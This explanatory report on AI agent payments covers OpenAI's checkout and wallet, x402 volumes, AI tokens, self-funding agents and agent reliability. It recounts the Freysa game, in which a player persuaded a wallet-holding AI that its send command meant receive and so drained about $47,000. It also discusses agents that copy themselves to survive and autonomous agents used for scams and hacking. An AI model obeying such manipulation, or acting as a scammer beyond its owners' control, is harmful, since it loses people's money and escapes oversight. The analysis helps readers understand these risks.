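OpenAI's first attempt was Instant Checkout, a feature announced in 2025 that let people buy products inside ChatGPT. It made mistakes, and few merchants adopted it, partly because OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through it. Albu (2026) reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase there as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. OpenAI dropped the feature in March 2026. People had to approve these purchases themselves, so the failure had little to do with cards or with agents acting alone.

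ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, is much closer to what Qureshi predicted. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it works. The user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved, so if she had approved the brown rug, she could hardly claim later that she never ordered it. She could still dispute the purchase if the rug arrived with a hole.

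Qureshi was right that OpenAI would require a human's approval, though five years may prove too long. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let agents make purchases without approval, within limits on amounts, categories or dates. Forestell expects something similar at Visa. He said that after someone has approved a thousand purchases, the agent will ask whether she wants it to stop checking with her. Neither company has said when this will happen.

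The other half of the forecast, that agents acting on their own would pay in stablecoins, looks less secure because the card companies want those customers too. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI say their system could eventually let coding agents buy computing power and access to other software, the kind of purchases x402 handles. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa's crypto team released a new version of its own wallet for agents in November. The wallet is called Visa CLI, and CLI usually stands for command-line interface, the kind of typed system that Qureshi considers one of crypto's advantages. Mastercard has tools that let an agent buy services for a business, such as advertisements for a coffee shop.

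Tinkerers can also use cards. A startup called AgentCard sells prepaid virtual cards for agents, and Johnson (2026) asks in *Not Fintech Investment Advice* whether such cards are already good enough for much of what agents buy.

Several companies are building for both cards and stablecoins. Stripe already accepts USDC from agents through x402, and its co-founder John Collison predicted a "torrent" of purchases by agents, according to The Block's *Stripe co-founder predicts 'torrent' of AI agent commerce powered by stablecoins* (2026). In March, Stripe and Paradigm launched Tempo, their blockchain for payments, along with a standard for agents that also handles ordinary currency through a partnership with Visa. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which The Stack dates to September 2025, sets rules for proving what a user authorised an agent to buy, and it works with both cards and stablecoins.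 By July 2026, Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe had all joined the foundation that now looks after x402, according to Dautner's *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* (2026). This fits Cohen's prediction that the card networks would absorb new ideas, and it suggests that they take x402 seriously.

So far, whether a human approves a purchase has mattered more than whether the agent pays by card or stablecoin. Some shops don't want agents as customers, whether they pay with USDC or a Visa card. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets.

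## Three things Qureshi thinks overhyped: AI tokens, self-funding agents and present-day agent payments

Qureshi expects agents to become heavy users of crypto, but he thinks people in the industry exaggerate how much of this is already happening. In the Forbes article on QOSHE, he compares the excitement to earlier crazes for the internet of things and the metaverse, when believers expected everything to change overnight with crypto at the centre. He has made the same complaint about AI tokens, agents that are supposed to fund themselves, and the payments agents make today.

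### AI tokens

In late 2024, traders rushed to buy tokens named after AI characters that posted on X. Owners usually had no claim on the character's earnings. The price depended mainly on attention, as it does with a memecoin (a token based on a joke or internet fad).

Qureshi opened his New Year predictions for 2025 by saying that he would annoy "a lot of people with bags", meaning holders of the tokens he was about to criticise. ForkLog (2025) reproduces the start of the thread. He wrote that most AI "agents" were chatbots with memecoins attached and did little on their own except post. He called them "Wizard of Oz" agents because people behind the scenes kept them from going off the rails. Without those people, he argued, anyone could talk a chatbot into embarrassing its owners or giving away its funds. If nobody had tricked an AI, he took that as a sign that someone was supervising it.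 An analyst at 0xResearch repeated the description approvingly and knew of no reliable way for an agent to use DeFi at the time.

One exception Qureshi named was Freysa, an AI in an online game that began in November 2024. Freysa controlled a wallet and had instructions never to give the money away. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to persuade it to do so, and most of the fees went into the prize. After 481 failed attempts, a player told Freysa that its command for sending money was really for receiving it, then offered to donate $100. Freysa used the command and sent the player all its money, about $47,000. Nobody stepped in to save the money, so Freysa passed Qureshi's test of a real agent. The game also showed why the owners of a valuable AI character would want someone watching it.

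News reports differ on when Qureshi expected the craze to end. Jakobson first gives the end of 2025, but later says it would not end until 2026. Muchai (2025), in *Memecoins vs. AI agent coins 2025 predictions by Dragonfly VC*, quotes Qureshi as saying the craze "will continue probably throughout 2025" and "will die off eventually". A full translation of the thread, *Dragonfly Managing Partner 2025 Prediction* (2025), adds that he expected users to turn against the chatbots in 2026, when they would be everywhere. The Block's *Dragonfly partner predicts 'AI agent' craze will continue throughout 2025* (2025) gives the same date. Qureshi compared the chatbots to a painting elephant, which amazes people the first time, however bad the painting, but not the thousandth.

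Prices fell much sooner than he expected. The tokens peaked at about $20 billion on January 6, less than a week after his thread, and lost 43.5% of their value within days, according to Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* (2025). The wider group of AI tokens, which includes projects such as markets for computing power, was worth $69.9 billion in December 2024, ForkLog reports. A year later, it was worth $16.8 billion or $25.4 billion, according to the price-tracking sites CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko respectively.

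Those comparisons start from a record high, which makes the fall look worse, but a general slump in crypto explains only a small part of it. The crypto market shrank by 10.4% in 2025, according to CoinGecko's *2025 Annual Crypto Industry Report* (2025). CryptoPotato's *Meme Coins and AI Post Negative Returns Despite Leading Crypto Narratives* (2025), which uses CoinGecko's data, reports that AI tokens lost an average of 50.2%. Memecoins lost 31.6%. Qureshi had predicted that AI-agent tokens would take market share from memecoins that year, and these returns suggest that they did not. He was right to doubt the tokens, but he had given the craze another year, and anyone who held them through 2025 for that reason would have lost a lot of money.

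His prediction about which agents would matter has held up better. In the same thread, he predicted that the important ones would write software, and that a team might launch an app with $10,000 of computing power instead of raising millions. By March 2026, the Solana Foundation's head of AI product told Forbes that AI was generating more than 70% of his team's code.

AI tokens still exist, and some have made crypto unpopular with the people who build agents. The hosts of Bankless recalled that memecoin traders had harassed Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, until he thought about deleting the project.

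Qureshi said he didn't know what investors should buy if agents take up crypto. He compared the question to asking what to buy if China lifted its crypto ban. Demand would rise for nearly everything, but it would be hard to say which tokens would gain most. Agents might just use the free command-line software that Bitcoin's first users had.

### Self-funding agents

A self-funding agent holds its own wallet and has to earn enough to pay for its computing. In December 2025, Qureshi predicted that agents would still not be "paying each other" in 2026. Seven weeks later, in the February essay, he wrote that agents finding each other and doing business was "already happening", citing Moltbook and Conway as examples.

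Moltbook is a discussion site that opened in late January 2026. AI agents write the posts and comments, and people are only supposed to read them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw it as part of a larger change. In *Into the mist* (2026), he described parts of the internet filling up with AI-run accounts that talk to one another, so that a human visitor feels as if they have walked into the middle of a conversation.

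The Moltbook post that Qureshi chose is weak evidence of agents working together. In the post, titled "Web3 agents: Why can't we find each other?", an agent was looking for partners to check DeFi code, but the post does not show that anyone joined it or paid it. In early February, before the essay came out, the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to outsiders. The records showed about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, and the site had no way to check that an AI had written a given post. Some of the agents could have been people posing as AI, much like the "Wizard of Oz" agents Qureshi had mocked a year earlier.

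Conway comes closer to a real self-funding agent. A user gives an agent founding instructions and a wallet containing some crypto, which the agent uses to pay for its computing. If the money runs out, the agent stops. It can also create altered copies of itself, in the hope that some will find a better way to earn. Qureshi wrote that Conway's agents "survive completely autonomously", but the project had come out only the day before, so nobody could yet know whether they would. Two weeks later, he told Bankless that Conway was still an experiment. Ryan Sean Adams thought it was partly performance art.

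In the same interview, Qureshi explained why most such agents would fail. Suppose an agent runs on one of Anthropic's models and spends $2 on computing to write a market report. A customer could buy the same computing from Anthropic and get a similar report for $2. The customer has no reason to pay the agent $3, and the agent loses money if it charges $1.50. Qureshi concludes that an agent cannot fund itself by taking jobs, because it would only be reselling its computing.

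This assumes that customers have the time and skill to use the model themselves. Many software companies profit from reselling access to AI models because they add something useful, such as a good design or access to a customer's files. Qureshi answers that a new agent has nothing to add. Good business ideas often come from unusual experience, but thousands of copies of the same model have all had the same training. If their owners simply tell them to make money, he expects them all to try the same few things, as a chatbot asked for a joke tends to tell the same bad ones.

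Trading doesn't solve the problem of how an agent would fund itself. If an ordinary model could make even a small profit on Polymarket, a trading firm like Jane Street would run 5,000 copies of it. The firm has faster connections to the markets, so its copies would take the profits before a hobbyist's agent could. To make money, an agent would need information or a method that the firm lacked. Qureshi made a similar point in his 2025 predictions, writing that AI would help traders in proportion to the money and data they already had.

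Adams asked whether a small push from a human would be enough, such as an owner telling an agent to build tools for other agents and charge for them through x402. Qureshi agreed that this could eventually work. He was objecting to agents that start with only a model and an order to get rich.

An agent called Felix took in $163,686 in 30 days by running an app store for other agents and selling a guide called "How to Hire an AI", according to the Forbes article. The article gives this revenue but not Felix's costs. Felix also had a push from the entrepreneur Nat Eliason and sold to people already excited about agents, so it is closer to Qureshi's exception than to a counterexample to his rule. Its token was worth only $1.5 million, less than ten times one month's sales.

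Qureshi thinks a self-funding agent's clearest advantage over a person is in crime. The police can't put it in jail. It can work all night, write code and pretend to be someone else, and investigators may not know which server it is running on. He expects many such agents to be scammers and hackers, and he told Bankless that a world full of them would be dangerous.

The law still has some power over self-funding agents. Whoever launched an agent can go to prison. The agent usually runs on computers rented from a company, which can shut it down, and if it keeps its money in USDC, Circle can freeze the tokens. But someone has to identify the agent or its wallet first, and by then it may have moved the money. There is also less need for an agent to own itself than Qureshi suggests, since a criminal could run the same scam with an agent and keep the profits.

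### How much agents pay through x402

On March 25, 2026, Qureshi wrote on X that crypto "has a bad habit of getting high on its own supply". He thought agent payments would become very important but were still at the experimental stage. As evidence, he said that x402 was handling about $1 million a day, according to Live Bitcoin News (2026). Other counts are far lower:

| Source | Period | Total | Average per day |
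|---|---|---|---|
| Qureshi, on X | March 2026 | not given | about $1 million |
| Artemis, in the Forbes article | May 2025 to March 2026 | about $30 million | about $90,000 |
| Artemis, for Visa | May 2025 to April 21, 2026 | $15.0 million | about $43,000 |
| The Big Whale | July 2026 | not given | about $30,000 |

The figures probably differ mainly in which payments they count. Anyone can set up both an agent and a service for it to buy from. If the owner of both sends the same $1,000 in a circle 100 times, the blockchain records $100,000 of payments, though nobody has bought anything. This is called wash trading, and people do it to make a service look busy. Developers also send payments to test their software. Artemis, a company that analyses blockchain data, tries to remove both kinds of payment. Qureshi's figure probably includes them, because at $1 million a day x402 would have reached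 in a month the total that Artemis counted over more than ten months.

Artemis's figures also differ. In March, it counted 107 million payments worth about $30 million, or 28 cents each. In April, Visa (2026) used Artemis data to report 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million, or about 14 cents each. A running total can't fall, so Artemis must have changed how it counted, perhaps by excluding more large payments as fake. Visa also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, which doesn't match its own totals. The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and Tempo launched in March, handled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

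By July, x402 was handling about $30,000 a day, according to The Big Whale's *Future of Finance* (2026), a summary of an event on agent payments. The Forbes article had put the number of sellers at about 3,900 in March. If that many sellers shared $30,000, they would average less than $8 a day each. Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis, argued that the number of sellers mattered more than the amount of money so early on. That's reasonable for a new standard, but accepting x402 is easy for sellers, so a long list of them doesn't show that agents want to buy what they sell.

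Qureshi cited $1 million a day to show how small the market was. The real figure may have been a small fraction of that, which would strengthen his case.

### Why 95% reliability is not enough

At NEARCON, a moderator asked Qureshi and Arjun Sethi of Kraken what share of their portfolios an AI could already manage better than they could. Qureshi said 5% and Sethi said 100%. Sethi added that he would put all his crypto under an autonomous agent within six to twelve months, according to CoinDesk's report, which MEXC republished. He also said Kraken was weeks or months away from offering its customers something similar, so he had a product to promote.

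Qureshi said that software which handles money correctly 90% of the time is useless for real business, and that 95% isn't enough either. Errors compound when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent has to make 20 transactions to move a saver's money between DeFi services, and each has a 95% chance of going right. The chance that all 20 go right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it rises to 82%, and at 99.9% to 98%.

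The calculation assumes that the agent can't notice and correct a mistake. Often it can, for example by simulating a transaction before signing it, but it can't undo a payment to the wrong address. The size of the mistake matters too. An agent that wastes one 25-cent payment in twenty is still useful if the other nineteen save its owner time, but an agent managing someone's savings could lose all of them in one bad transfer.

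Alex Rawitz, who runs AI at the payments company Crossmint, suggested a lower standard at the Big Whale event. He said an agent that buys supplies for a company only has to be better than the staff who do it now, just as self-driving cars only have to be safer than human drivers. Qureshi uses the same comparison for his self-driving wallet. Qureshi and Sethi disagree about how soon agents will be good enough, and Rawitz also thought in July that agents had a long way to go.

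Qureshi's best evidence on this came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He told Bankless that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 14 hours. METR measures how long the task would take a human, and the agent may finish much sooner, though Qureshi sometimes spoke as if an owner could leave the agent alone for 14 hours. A 50% success rate is far below what he demands when agents handle money. He said people who left an agent running overnight often found it had spent $300 on nothing useful.

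Labs have released much stronger models since then, but the models have improved most at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as coding. In July, Wiblin (2026) reported that models still struggled with complicated real-world tasks. Researchers were testing them by having them manage an actual shop and café, which meant dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Those tests are closer than coding tests to the automated businesses Qureshi imagines.

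### How long Qureshi thinks it will take

In his March post, Qureshi compared agents to the computer mouse, which dates from 1964 but took decades to become common. He thought OpenClaw was too unreliable to handle money, largely because labs had not trained their models on the kind of work people gave it. The labs now had plenty of records of people using it, so he expected models trained on those records within months. He thought these models would bring in early adopters, who try a new technology once it works reasonably well, but that the larger group who wait for others to try it first were still years away.

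*The API economy may soon grow by tens of millions of customers* (Roberts, 2026) describes a slower version of this forecast, in which even the move from tinkerers to early adopters takes years, though Roberts expected agent payments to arrive sooner. The comparison with the mouse may also be too pessimistic. Few people had use for a mouse until they owned a computer with a graphical screen, while anyone with a smartphone can already use an AI agent.

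So far, the slower forecast looks more accurate. Sam Ragsdale, whose startup helps agents pay for data, told Roberts in March that the industry wanted to grow a thousandfold by the end of the year. Four months later, Rawitz said nobody had yet shown that agents were real customers. He thought their payments might reach billions of dollars in about three years, and that even this would be extraordinary growth. To reach $1 billion a year, x402 would have to handle about $2.7 million a day, some 90 times its daily volume in July.
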